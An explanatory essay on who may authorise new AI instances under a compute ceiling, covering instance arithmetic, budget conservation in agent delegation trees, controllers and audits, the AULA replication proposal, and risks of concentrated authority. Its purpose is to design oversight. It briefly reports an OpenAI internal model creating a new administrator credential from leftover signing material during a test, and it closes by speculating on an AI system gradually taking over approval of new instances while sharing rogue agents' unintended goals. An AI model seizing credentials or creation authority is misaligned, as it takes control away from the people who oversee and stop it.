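# Who may create new AI instances under a compute ceiling: dividing, signing and enforcing the authority

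## Instances, compute ceilings and the power to authorise

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto specialised chips, known as accelerators, and gives it an input. One set of weights can serve many tasks at once. Each running process with its own task and context (the text and data it works from) is one instance of the model.

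The number of instances running at once depends on how much computing power, or compute, the operator assigns to them. A compute ceiling is the most computation that all the instances together may use, either as a rate or as a total over some period. Every company has a ceiling of sorts, since its hardware is finite. A company could choose a lower one, and several companies or states could agree to share one. Somebody has to decide who may start new instances under the ceiling. That power might belong to one executive or one firm, or to several parties who must all agree.

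### From one file to many instances

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into a development phase, when its makers train it, and a deployment phase, when many copies of it can run. "Copies" is imprecise here, because an operator can put more AI to work in at least three ways that leave different traces.

Creating an AI instance takes the fewest resources when the hardware already holds the model's weights. The operator opens a new context, a scheduling program finds room for it on the chips, and the instance starts work. When the task ends, little remains apart from logs.

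Copying the weights to machines that lack them is more consequential than starting an instance on machines that already have them. The weights stay on the new machines after every process there has ended, and whoever controls those machines can start instances from them later. Both acts fall under replication, which means making a further running copy of an AI system, wherever the weights are stored.

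An operator can also give a running instance more compute without creating another instance. The running instance may then work faster, reason longer before it answers, or launch larger experiments, so it may manage tasks it could not manage before.

A rule about one of these acts does not restrict the other two. If a regulator required a permit for each transfer of weights, an operator could still double the number of instances on machines that already hold the weights.

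Most current debate concerns agents rather than bare instances. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model with two layers of software. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold gives the model tools and memory. For counting, an agent is roughly an instance with this software around it. The match is imperfect because an agent waiting for a program to finish uses hardly any of the model's compute.

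### How many instances fit under a ceiling

The relation between a ceiling and a number of instances is a division:

N = C / c

C is the ceiling, c is the average compute per instance, and N is the largest number of instances that can run at once. Suppose C is 10,000 accelerators and each accelerator serves 20 instances. Then c is 0.05 accelerators, and N is 10,000 / 0.05, or 200,000. If the operator halves the compute per instance, c falls to 0.025 and N rises to 400,000 without any additional chips.

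The figure of 20 is illustrative. The real number depends on model size, chip type, context length and how slow a response users will accept. It also has an upper bound for any given model, because every context takes up memory.

The number of instances also depends on what an inspector counts. Large models often do not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread a single copy of the weights over several. If each copy in the example occupies eight accelerators, the 10,000 accelerators hold 1,250 copies, and each copy serves 160 instances. An inspector who counts running processes finds 200,000, while one who counts copies of the weights finds 1,250, and still finds 1,250 after the halving.

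The formula also uses an average, but instances vary a good deal in how much compute they use. One instance that runs training experiments on 100 accelerators uses as much compute as 2,000 ordinary instances.

A ceiling on total use limits the work done over a period but, unlike a ceiling on the rate, does not limit how many instances run at once. Only the available hardware limits that number. Ten thousand accelerators running for a day supply 240,000 accelerator-hours, enough for 4.8 million instance-hours at the original c. The operator could use them to run 200,000 instances all day or, if it had 240,000 accelerators, 4.8 million instances for one hour.

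Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, describes agents working in parallel on an open problem in AI safety. They ran for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, which presumably includes the experiments as well as running the agents. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 8 agents for 100 hours or 80 agents for 10 hours.

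### What a ceiling leaves open

So a compute ceiling does not fix the number of instances. It does not fix their capability either, because an operator can bring about the halving in the example in two very different ways.

The operator could run 400,000 instances instead of 200,000 under the same compute ceiling by slowing each one to half speed. They would do about as much work in total, and little would change except how many tasks are open at once. If the operator's engineers instead found a way to run the same model at the same speed on half the compute, 400,000 instances would do twice the work under the same ceiling. A better model that needs the same compute to run would raise capability without changing any term in the formula.

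Efficiency gains of this kind may already be speeding up AI research considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from gains in compute efficiency rather than growth in absolute compute. The staff member was writing in a personal capacity, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but Anthropic chose not to let METR publish exactly what was driving the speed-up.

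Limiting capability therefore requires a way to measure it, and the leading companies have begun to discuss one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing developers by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any later training. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithmic version of this measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since dropped below 0.8. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

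Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan points out, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Even so, a limit on loss and a compute ceiling can't replace each other, because the first restricts which model may exist and the second restricts how much of it may run.

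A separate limit on the number of instances, M, would stop the operator from dividing the same compute among more than M instances. The number of instances, N, could then be no larger than M or C / c, whichever is smaller, where C is the compute ceiling and c is the compute per instance. If M is 200,000 in the example and the operator halves c, the count stays at 200,000 and half the accelerators sit idle, unless the operator gives the spare compute back to the existing instances.

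The best reason to cap the number of instances is that human attention is limited. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A cap would limit the number of separate lines of work that people have to follow.

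A limit on the number of instances would not limit how much each one produces, which can grow with speed and efficiency. An operator under pressure could also give one instance ten tasks and report it as one instance. Such a limit looks more useful as a supplement to a compute ceiling than as a replacement for it.

### Why limit compute at all

Compute is a very imperfect proxy, but it can still be a basis for control because the alternatives are harder to restrict. Data, algorithms and trained weights are easy to share, and one person's use of them does not prevent another's. Hardware is different, and Sastry and colleagues give three properties that make it governable, along with a supply chain in which a few firms dominate several key steps.

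- Compute is detectable. Large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable. People can measure computing power, report it and verify the report.

These properties carry over quite directly to instances. Copying a file of weights is very easy, but every copy needs chips to run. Control over the chips therefore limits how many instances can run, even when control over the file has failed.

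The argument from detectability applies to compute at industrial scale. Ten accelerators at the example's rate would run 200 instances, and nobody will find ten accelerators by looking for unusual power consumption, so unauthorised copies could run at that scale without being detected this way. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of such controls, but they accept that some specialised models could be dangerous without much compute.

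The other qualification is that C is easier for an outsider to measure than c or N. An inspector can estimate C by counting the chips in a data centre. To learn c or N, the inspector needs to know what the chips are running, which usually means relying on the operator's records. This is a practical reason to put the main limit on compute, even if one cares more about the number of instances.

### Five powers

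Controlling the number of AI instances involves at least five decisions, and different people can make them.

1. Setting the ceiling means choosing C, the unit that measures it and the period it covers.
2. Dividing the ceiling means turning it into allocations, the parts that go to a team, project, company, state or individual instance.
3. Approving new instances means deciding that a particular instance or copy may exist and may draw on an allocation.
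4. Stopping instances means ending a process or withdrawing its compute.
5. Auditing means checking whether the holders of the other four powers did what they claim to have done.

Creation authority, the recognised power to approve new instances or copies and give them compute, mainly involves the third of these but also part of the second. An approval has no effect without compute, so whoever divides the budget can block an approver by allocating none. A department with a generous allocation and the freedom to approve its own instances can create many more of them by cutting c, without the consent of whoever set the ceiling.

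It can make sense to let one person stop an instance but require several to approve it, because a mistaken approval may put the instance to work on something its operator cannot undo. A mistaken stop usually loses some work, which the operator can often start again. The exception is an instance on which something urgent depends, such as one helping to run a hospital's systems.

In the simplest arrangement, a single organisation holds all five. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent in the system and can act on the whole system without asking anyone. Once several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, none of them can do this alone. Singular governance is easier to run, but concentrating authority carries its own dangers.

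### The scale inside one company

Anthropic offers the clearest public view of how large such a system has become. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Soni's Reuters report on the post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, says that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* specifies that the count refers to Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

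The figure of 30,000 therefore leaves out agents on the company's other internal platforms and every instance that serves customers. Estimating a ceiling from it would also require knowing how much compute each agent used. At a hypothetical rate of 20 instances per accelerator, 30,000 agents would fit on 1,500 accelerators, but research agents that launch their own experiments could need many times more.

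The only available proxy for growth in the number of agents is the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude at customer prices. It rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Heavier use per agent, rather than more agents, could account for part of the rise.

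Some of the five powers are visible in these disclosures. One is the division of the budget, with about 6% of research compute going to safety work in a sample week in July. Soni adds that Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because the company counted compute as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out and can block it, a power similar to ending an instance but narrower. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or a little over 21,000. The published rate does not show how often anyone ended an instance. A second system reviews activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human, Mint reports.

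Auditing is the least settled part. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and METR has already carried out a separate review with unusually deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern, but the redactions leave the public trusting the auditor's conclusions without being able to examine most of what supports them.

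People may no longer be making all the approval decisions. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that agents could already delegate hours of work to other agents. When delegating a task means starting a new instance, the delegating agent is using creation authority and part of someone's compute allocation.

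## Dividing a compute budget among instances that create more instances

An agent that can start other agents needs a limit on what all of them use together. The obvious approach is to cap each agent, and it fails surprisingly fast. Suppose a project has an allocation of 1,000 units of compute. Its manager gives the first agent a cap of 100 units and lets it create three children, each with the same cap and the same right to create three more. The manager expects about ten agents. After two generations there are already 13, entitled to 1,300 units between them. After four generations the number of agents is

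1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

and together they are entitled to 12,100 units, about twelve times what the manager intended. No agent has exceeded its cap. Reid and colleagues count replicating agent populations among the failures that arise in a system as a whole, and this one needs no misconduct by any individual agent.

Lowering the cap a little in each generation barely reduces the total. With caps of 100, 99, 98, 97 and 96, the 121 agents are still entitled to 11,674 units. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for agents that delegate work, includes a rule that ceilings on compute cost and delegation depth can only fall from one agent to the next. The depth ceiling eventually stops the tree from growing, but a rule that compares each child with its parent can't limit the total, because it never adds up the siblings' caps.

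The underlying mistake is to copy a compute budget as if it were a permission. A parent can give three children the right to read a file, and the four of them can still read only that file. But if a parent with 100 units of compute gives each child a budget of 100, the children's budgets total 300 units, 200 more than the parent had, even if it keeps none for itself.

### A rule that holds for every branch

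The remedy is to take each child's allocation out of its parent's. For every agent,

u + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B

where B is the agent's allocation, u is what the agent itself has used, and b₁ to bₖ are the amounts reserved for its k children. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, call this kind of constraint a conservation law, since delegation can move a budget around but never enlarge it.

If every agent obeys the rule, the whole tree stays within the first agent's allocation. An agent without children can use no more than its own allocation. A parent's branch uses the parent's own compute plus whatever its children's branches use. The children's branches use at most the sum of their reservations, and the rule keeps that sum plus the parent's own use within the parent's allocation. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the top. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable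 Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves the result this way for budgets with six separate limits. The rule must hold for each limit separately, so a child can't trade some of its tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for more processor time than its parent has. Retries count against the same budget, and the software can check a planned tree before it calls a model.

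The manager's project could still have 121 agents under this rule. If each agent keeps a quarter of what it receives and passes a quarter to each of three children, the first agent keeps 250 units and each agent four generations below it gets just under 4. The rule limits total compute but not the number of agents. Requiring each agent to keep at least 10 units that it could not pass on would limit the tree to 100 agents at a time. Requiring only that each agent receive at least 10 units would be much weaker, because each agent could keep one unit and pass the rest to a single child, forming a chain of almost 1,000 agents.

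### A creation request, step by step

Suppose a parent instance has an allocation of 1,000 compute units, has used 150 and has reserved 350 for existing children. It asks to create another child with 200 of the 500 units it has left. The request goes to a controller, which is software outside the instances that keeps the ledger of allocations, because an instance that kept its own ledger could rewrite it.

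1. The controller checks the parent's right to create. Having enough compute is not the same as having permission: in *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, the budget limits how much permitted work may run but does not authorise any of it. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, the controlling software looks up the parent's permissions in the ledger and refuses a request that goes beyond them, rather than trimming it to fit. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, is stricter still. A human must sign the certificate and policy of every sub-agent.

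2. The controller reserves the compute. The request for 200 fits within the 500 free units, so the controller sets 200 aside before the child starts.

3. It deducts the reservation from the parent, whose free balance falls to 300. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, calls this splitting the budget. The child's allowance leaves the parent's, so they can't both spend it, and a child can't be unlimited in any resource in which its parent is limited.

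4. The controller registers the child, recording at least its parent, its allocation and the model it runs. *L3M* places each child's name under its parent's name, much like a folder inside a folder, so one lookup finds every descendant.

5. It meters what the child uses. *Agent libOS* charges each use to the process responsible and to all its ancestors. The resources it counts include processor time and the running time of programs that the agent launches. A budget that counted only tokens would miss a research agent's experiments.

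6. When the child finishes, the controller returns what is unspent. If the child used 120 of its 200 units, 80 go back to the parent. The parent's recorded use rises from 150 to 270, and its free balance from 300 to 380.

7. If something goes wrong, the controller revokes the whole branch. It should first block new creation anywhere in the branch, because a descendant could otherwise start more children while the controller is still working through the list.

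How much compute a child can return when it stops depends on whether the ceiling limits the rate of use or the total. If it limits the rate, a child that occupied 200 accelerators frees all 200. Under a ceiling on total use, the child can return only what it didn't consume. If software returned the full reservation anyway, a parent could reuse the same 200 units for one child after another.

### Two approvals at the same moment

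The order of these steps matters because requests can arrive together. Suppose a project has 100 free units, and a coding agent and a testing agent each request a child instance with 80 units. The controller reads a balance of 100 and approves the coding agent's request. Before recording the deduction, it reads the same balance for the testing agent and approves that request too. It has now approved 160 units, 60 more than the project has, although each approval looked correct.

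Reserving first prevents this, provided that the controller checks and reduces the balance in a single uninterruptible step. The coding agent's request then reduces the balance to 20 before the controller checks the testing agent's request, so the controller refuses the second request. *Agent libOS* includes a preliminary check that can reject hopeless requests early, but only a separate reservation sets any of the budget aside.

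Programmers do make this mistake in practice. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed budget overruns in agent software and found a race of this kind in 11 of them. When he reproduced the race, a version without proper coordination exceeded its cap in all 30 runs, while three properly coordinated versions, including an ordinary counter with a lock, stayed within it in 30 runs each. Khan proposes a type of budget that a program can hand over but not copy, so code that spends a budget after giving it away is rejected before it can run. He acknowledges that a correctly written counter achieves the same result, but with the special type programmers don't have to remember the lock.

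Reservation can tie up more of the budget than a task needs, because nobody knows the exact amount in advance. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost of a model call on average, although the median was only 2.5. At the average ratio, a project with 1,000 units could have only about 160 units of real work under way at once. A more exact estimate brings the ratio close to 1 but adds one or two seconds to each call. The estimate can also be too low, because providers of reasoning models charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output does not cover. Khan therefore treats his method as a second line of defence for those models.

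A child that stops responding is harder to handle. Suppose it holds 80 units. The controller refunds them and the parent starts a replacement with the same amount, but the original child never stopped working. Together the two children may use 160 units, even though the ledger balanced at every moment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that a rule on parent and child allocations can't prevent this. The safe course is to leave the reservation charged until the outcome is known. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only if the work certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

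This favors staying under the ceiling but leaves a crashed child's compute unused for some time. An operator that controls the hardware can return the compute to the budget sooner by first ending the process and confirming that it has ended.

### Team quotas and transferable keys

Operators of computing clusters, large pools of machines that many users share, usually divide them by quota. Amazon's documentation for the AWS command *CreateComputeQuota* describes a current example. An administrator assigns a team a number of machines or accelerators, or an amount of memory. The administrator can also let teams lend and borrow idle compute, cap how much a team may borrow, set each team's weight in dividing spare compute, and let more important tasks displace less important ones.

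The command assigns compute to a team and has no field for an individual instance or its children. It can keep one team from using another's share. But if an agent inside the team creates 120 others, the quota limits their total compute but doesn't divide it among them.

KeyKOS, an operating system that began running commercial work in 1983, instead let a program hold and pass on the right to consume a resource. Hardy's *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985) calls such rights keys, and a program could do only what its keys allowed. The company Tymshare built the system to sell computing to customers who shared a machine without trusting one another, and it wanted more accurate accounting than any system then offered.

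In KeyKOS, programs got processor time from meters. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, describe a meter key as the right to run for the time the meter holds. A prime meter represented all time from the present onwards, and anyone with a meter key could build further meters beneath it. A program could run only if an unbroken chain of meters connected it to the prime meter, and each meter in the chain counted the time the program used. When a meter reached zero, the programs that depended on it stopped. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, in *Security in KeyKOS*, add that a stopped program lost no information and could continue once somebody supplied more time. When a meter ran out, the system alerted a separate program called the meter's keeper, which decided whether to supply more.

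Storage came from space banks, which worked similarly. A department that had paid for a megabyte received a key to a bank holding 256 pages of four kilobytes each. It could set up smaller banks under its own, each with a limit. A single instruction reclaimed everything that anyone had obtained from a given bank. Removing one link in a chain of meters likewise stopped everything below it from running.

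Programs in KeyKOS could copy their keys without gaining extra time, because a key only pointed to a meter and all its copies drew on the same counter. In Khan's design, the budget itself passes from one part of a program to another, so copying it would let the program use the same compute allowance twice.

A single shared meter holding 1,000 units would also have limited the 121 agents to 1,000 units in total, even though their individual caps added up to 12,100. But the caps would no longer have guaranteed each agent its compute. An agent could have run out halfway through a task because distantly related agents had emptied the meter.

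A reservation protects the agent from that, but leaves compute idle whenever the agent asks for too much. *AESP* uses both methods, reserving each child's limit from the parent's budget and also charging the parent for everything the child spends. Borrowing between teams in a cluster is another kind of compromise, where each team has a definite share and lends out whatever it isn't using. Which method suits AI agents probably depends on how much damage an agent does by stopping partway through its work.

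Transferable rights are harder to audit than quotas. An administrator can list every team's quota, but in KeyKOS each user saw only their own storage, and there was no common view of how much existed or was left. Programs could also pass keys to one another, so knowing who first received a right was not enough to determine who held it later. Rajunas and colleagues dealt with this by restricting where keys could go. If creation authority were a transferable token, an outside auditor would need more, such as a register of every transfer.

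### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of roughly this kind, with legal force. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry ties each AI agent to a responsible person or company, which sets out what the agent may do in legal instruments that software can read. A checkpoint called the legal interlock compares each governed act with those instruments beforehand. It can allow the act, block it, or refer doubtful cases to the responsible person or company (escalation).

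Under an old common law rule, an agent, meaning someone who acts for another, may not delegate without the principal's authority. The rule does not apply to an AI agent because it is not an agent in law. Blycha and colleagues argue that the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly, since an AI agent can create others faster and in greater numbers than any principal could review. Under AULA, the responsible person therefore decides about replication in advance.

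The proposal calls any agent that another agent creates a replicant, whether it is an exact copy or has a different function. An agent and its replicants form a collection, and each collection answers to one responsible person. A replication policy settles

- whether an agent may replicate, and for what purpose;
- how many replicants it may create, and how many generations deep;
- which models, platforms and machines they may run on;
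- which instruments they inherit, and how long their credentials last;
- what ceilings apply to their permissions and to the value of what they do;
- whether replication needs further approval, possibly from several parties.

Legislation could set a minimum policy for each class of agent, and the company deploying the agent would add its own. The interlock checks every replication against the policy and allows it only if the replicant receives its own entry in the registry beneath its creator's. It also blocks messages for a replicant that has no entry, which should stop an agent from working through an unregistered copy. The same rules require a replicant's removal once its task is complete.

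AULA requires a replicant's permissions to lie within those of its creator. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't limit total compute, since all 121 agents in the earlier example would satisfy the same kind of bound. For compute, AULA's separate mandate for the whole collection is more important because it sets aggregate ceilings, which no instrument for a single replicant could enforce. An operator would still need an accounting rule to divide an aggregate ceiling among the replicants.

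The value ceilings also limit what a replicating agent can spend on compute and data for its replicants. This works well for compute the agent has to buy, but an agent may not need to buy anything to start a process on machines it already uses. Control would then depend on the sandbox, the restricted software environment in which the collection runs.

Every replicant can raise escalations, so a growing collection could soon overwhelm the person who has to answer them. AULA therefore limits the rate of escalation for the collection as well as for each agent. If the collection exceeds its limit, the interlock narrows what the collection may do or suspends further replication until the responsible person has caught up. This ties the collection's growth to that person's capacity to oversee it.

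No agent may approve an escalation from a replicant it created, because the decision would then return to the collection the escalation was meant to check. *AESP* similarly sends every request for review to the human and doesn't let a parent approve its sub-agent's request. Blycha and colleagues, however, expect a machine-learning system trained on the responsible person's past decisions to handle some cases eventually. It could deny an act, narrow an agent's authority or require further approval, but never widen that authority.

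Each sub-agent's credential derives from the credential of the agent that created it, so revoking the credential of an orchestrator (an agent that directs others) also revokes the credentials of every agent beneath it. The system can also reduce an agent's scope after an unexpected burst of replication, even if the agent has not yet broken any clause.

All of this is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions and call for simulations, such as one comparing equal controls on every replicant with a combination of master and individual controls. They expect the sandbox, the collection's mandate and the individual mandates to reduce harm more together than any one alone. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. They also concede that AULA does not stop anyone from running an open-weight model on hardware outside the scheme.

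### How budgets fail in current agent software

Existing software falls far short of this. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents), including ones from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All eight could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a formal cost budget or a conservation rule for delegation. Ye and Tan were promoting an alternative, and their comparison may already be out of date because such software changes quickly. Their findings are consistent with Khan's catalogue of 63 overruns, which came from 21 frameworks between 2023 and 2026.

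Khan does not claim to know how common overruns are. He collected public reports of failures, which can't be used to estimate how often budgets work, and his sample leaves out closed platforms. Two people who sorted the reports independently agreed well on which were confirmed incidents, but only moderately on their causes. The catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur in software from unrelated developers, but weaker evidence about which cause is most common.

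A known fault of budget caps is that they can stop agents too late. Paperclip is software for running a team of agents like a small company, with managers, budgets and a human board. Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run* explains that the system checks recorded spending only when a run finishes. In its example, an agent with a monthly cap of $50 has spent $47 when a run costing $6 ends, so the pause takes effect at $53. Other runs in progress can push the total higher. Ten runs of that size under a company-wide cap could add as much as $60. Paperclip acknowledges this and advises customers to set a cap they could tolerate exceeding by one run.

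Spending can overshoot a very small cap many times over. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, reports on his company's own tests with a ceiling of one cent, in which two runs stopped after estimated spending had reached about 48 cents and 40 cents. These figures are estimates of usage under a subscription rather than invoices, and two runs are very little evidence. More tellingly, the test protocol had described the ceiling as a reservation, but it only stopped runs that had already crossed it.

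Software can also count usage as zero. Paperclip records $0 for each run that uses a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, because the provider doesn't charge separately for it. This is reasonable for tracking money, but it would be useless as a limit on compute, since an agent could run all month on a subscription without its recorded spending increasing.

Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* had two plainer errors. It accepted negative amounts, although the formula for conservation holds only if every reservation is zero or more. A parent with 100 units that gave a child −50 would have ended up with 150. The software also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The developers fixed both errors in version 0.0.4.

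Paperclip gets some of the division of authority right. To add another agent, an agent must submit a hiring request that names the AI system, the monthly budget and the agent the new one would report to. The request then waits for a human's approval. Agents can't raise their own budgets. Each agent's cap applies independently of the company-wide cap, so the agents' caps can add up to more than the company's, much as meters in KeyKOS could.

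However, anything paused only for budget reasons resumes automatically when monthly budgets reset at midnight UTC on the first of each month, according to Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it*. An agent paused on the 30th because it was stuck in an expensive loop could start running again two days later without anyone having checked it.

A gateway, a server through which agents send their requests to a model, can refuse a request before the model runs. According to Paperclip, agents can bypass the gateway by contacting the provider directly, and accounting delays can still allow small overruns. Most of these tools also count dollars or tokens, which only roughly track compute use. To enforce a compute ceiling, an operator would need to meter accelerator time in the program that schedules it or on the chips themselves.

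## What goes wrong when one actor holds the authority

Every rule for dividing compute starts from a first allocation, and none of them constrains whoever issues it. A controller can limit 121 agents to a combined 1,000 units. But if the manager raises that limit to 10,000, the agents can use ten times as much compute, and every check further down the tree will still pass.

When one person or company holds all five powers, from setting the ceiling to auditing, the arrangement is only as reliable as that holder. Even an honest holder can mistype a number, lose a key or fall ill.

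### Mistakes, stolen credentials and absence

Suppose a manager means to raise a project's allocation from 1,000 units to 1,200 but types 12,000. The controller accepts the command because the manager has the authority to give it. When agents ask to create children, the controller finds plenty of room and approves every request. The ledger balances throughout because it doesn't record what the manager meant to type. Someone notices the mistake when another project runs short or the electricity bill arrives. A second approver would probably have asked why the project needed twelve times as much compute.

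A thief who obtains the only valid credential can start new instances and prevent the owner from stopping them. The controller starts the instances because the signature on the thief's approval is genuine. The thief can then use the same credential to register a new one and cancel the owner's. The thief could also be an AI model. During a test at OpenAI, an internal model used leftover signing material to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

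When one person's signature is enough to authorize new instances, an attacker needs to coerce only that person. Coercion is harder to guard against than theft, because a holder who signs under threat still produces a valid signature, however securely the key is stored. A criminal might threaten the holder's family, and a government might threaten to close the company.

The holder may also be ill, on a flight or dead. If the controller refuses all requests while the holder is unavailable, urgent work is delayed and temporary permissions lapse. An organisation can avoid this by giving a deputy a spare credential, but the deputy then has the full authority, even if nobody meant to share it. The holder's absence is most dangerous when nobody else can stop instances. In the earlier example, 200,000 instances would do 1.6 million instance-hours of work while the holder slept for eight hours.

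OpenAI now guards against this to some extent. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious monitoring alerts go to the company's safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### Starving safety work of compute

Under a fixed ceiling, giving compute to safety work leaves less for work that earns money or improves the model, so whoever divides the compute has a reason to keep the safety share small. Compute is scarce enough for this to matter. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because use of its new model, Astra, had strained capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

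OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the instances it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, the 10,000 accelerators that could serve 200,000 unmonitored instances can serve only about 167,000 monitored ones. A holder of the authority who was under commercial pressure could switch the monitoring off to run 20% more instances, and perhaps nobody would notice until something went wrong.

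The best-known case of a team allegedly being starved of compute is OpenAI's superalignment team. The company launched it in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. In the launch post, OpenAI warned that such AI might lead to human extinction, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to the work.

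About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the pledge. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's total compute never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately reply when Quartz asked about this. Goldman (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike had already resigned by then and that OpenAI had folded the team into its wider research.

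These accounts come from unnamed sources, some of whom may have had a grievance. The pledge was also vague. One source said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team received 1–2% of compute, which would be less than half of even the smaller amount. But the comparison is rough, because the summary doesn't specify which total the percentage refers to, and a company's compute can grow a great deal in a year.

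The pledge would have worked better if OpenAI had set aside the team's share of the compute budget at the start, because its leaders would then have had to take compute back openly. Instead, the team had to ask for chips and the leaders could say no, with no clear figure to measure the refusals against.

OpenAI's next change to its safety arrangements did not address this. In May 2024 it created a board committee to spend 90 days evaluating its safeguards, according to Gulf News. It later gave the committee the significant power to delay model launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*), but that power doesn't provide a research team with chips.

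Concentrated authority can also favour safety work. After tightening security in August 2026, OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first, while many other workloads remained paused. OpenAI's leaders could just as easily put other work ahead of safety.

### How a large share of compute becomes larger

Compute can help a team win more compute. A team with extra compute runs more instances, which produce more results. The manager sees those results and gives the team a larger share next time. Since the ceiling is fixed, the other teams' shares fall.

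How far this goes depends on the returns to compute. Suppose two teams start with 60% and 40% of a project's budget, and each quarter the manager divides the budget in proportion to the results of the previous quarter. If a team's results grow as its compute raised to the power a, then

r′ = rᵃ

where r is the ratio between the teams' shares in one quarter and r′ is the ratio in the next. The ratio starts at 60/40, or 1.5. If a is 1, it stays there. If a is 1.2, the larger team has 73% after five quarters and 92% after ten. If a is 0.8, its share falls to 53% after five quarters, and the advantage gradually disappears.

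Normally *a* should be below 1, because the hundredth agent on a problem often repeats what the other 99 have done. But some experiments are impossible below a certain size. And if the manager rewards success more than proportionally, a small lead can grow even when returns to compute diminish.

Safety teams are at a disadvantage in a contest for compute because their success often means that something didn't happen. A holder of the authority who runs one of the competing teams can also easily award it more compute, and a holder who relies on one team's AI instances for advice about allocation may favor that team without noticing.

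### An AI system as the holder

An AI system could gradually acquire the authority to create new instances. People might first ask it to recommend which requests to approve, because requests arrive faster than anyone can read them. If the recommendations are sensible, people may stop checking most of them. Eventually the system approves requests by itself, more instances run, and those instances make more requests. By then, taking the job back would slow down everything that depends on the approvals.

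If the approving system and the requesting agents use the same weights, they may share the same faults. When an agent overestimates how many helpers it needs, the approver could make the same mistake. If the agents have goals that their developers did not intend, the approver may have them too, and it would already hold the authority to approve new instances, which a rogue agent would otherwise have to steal.

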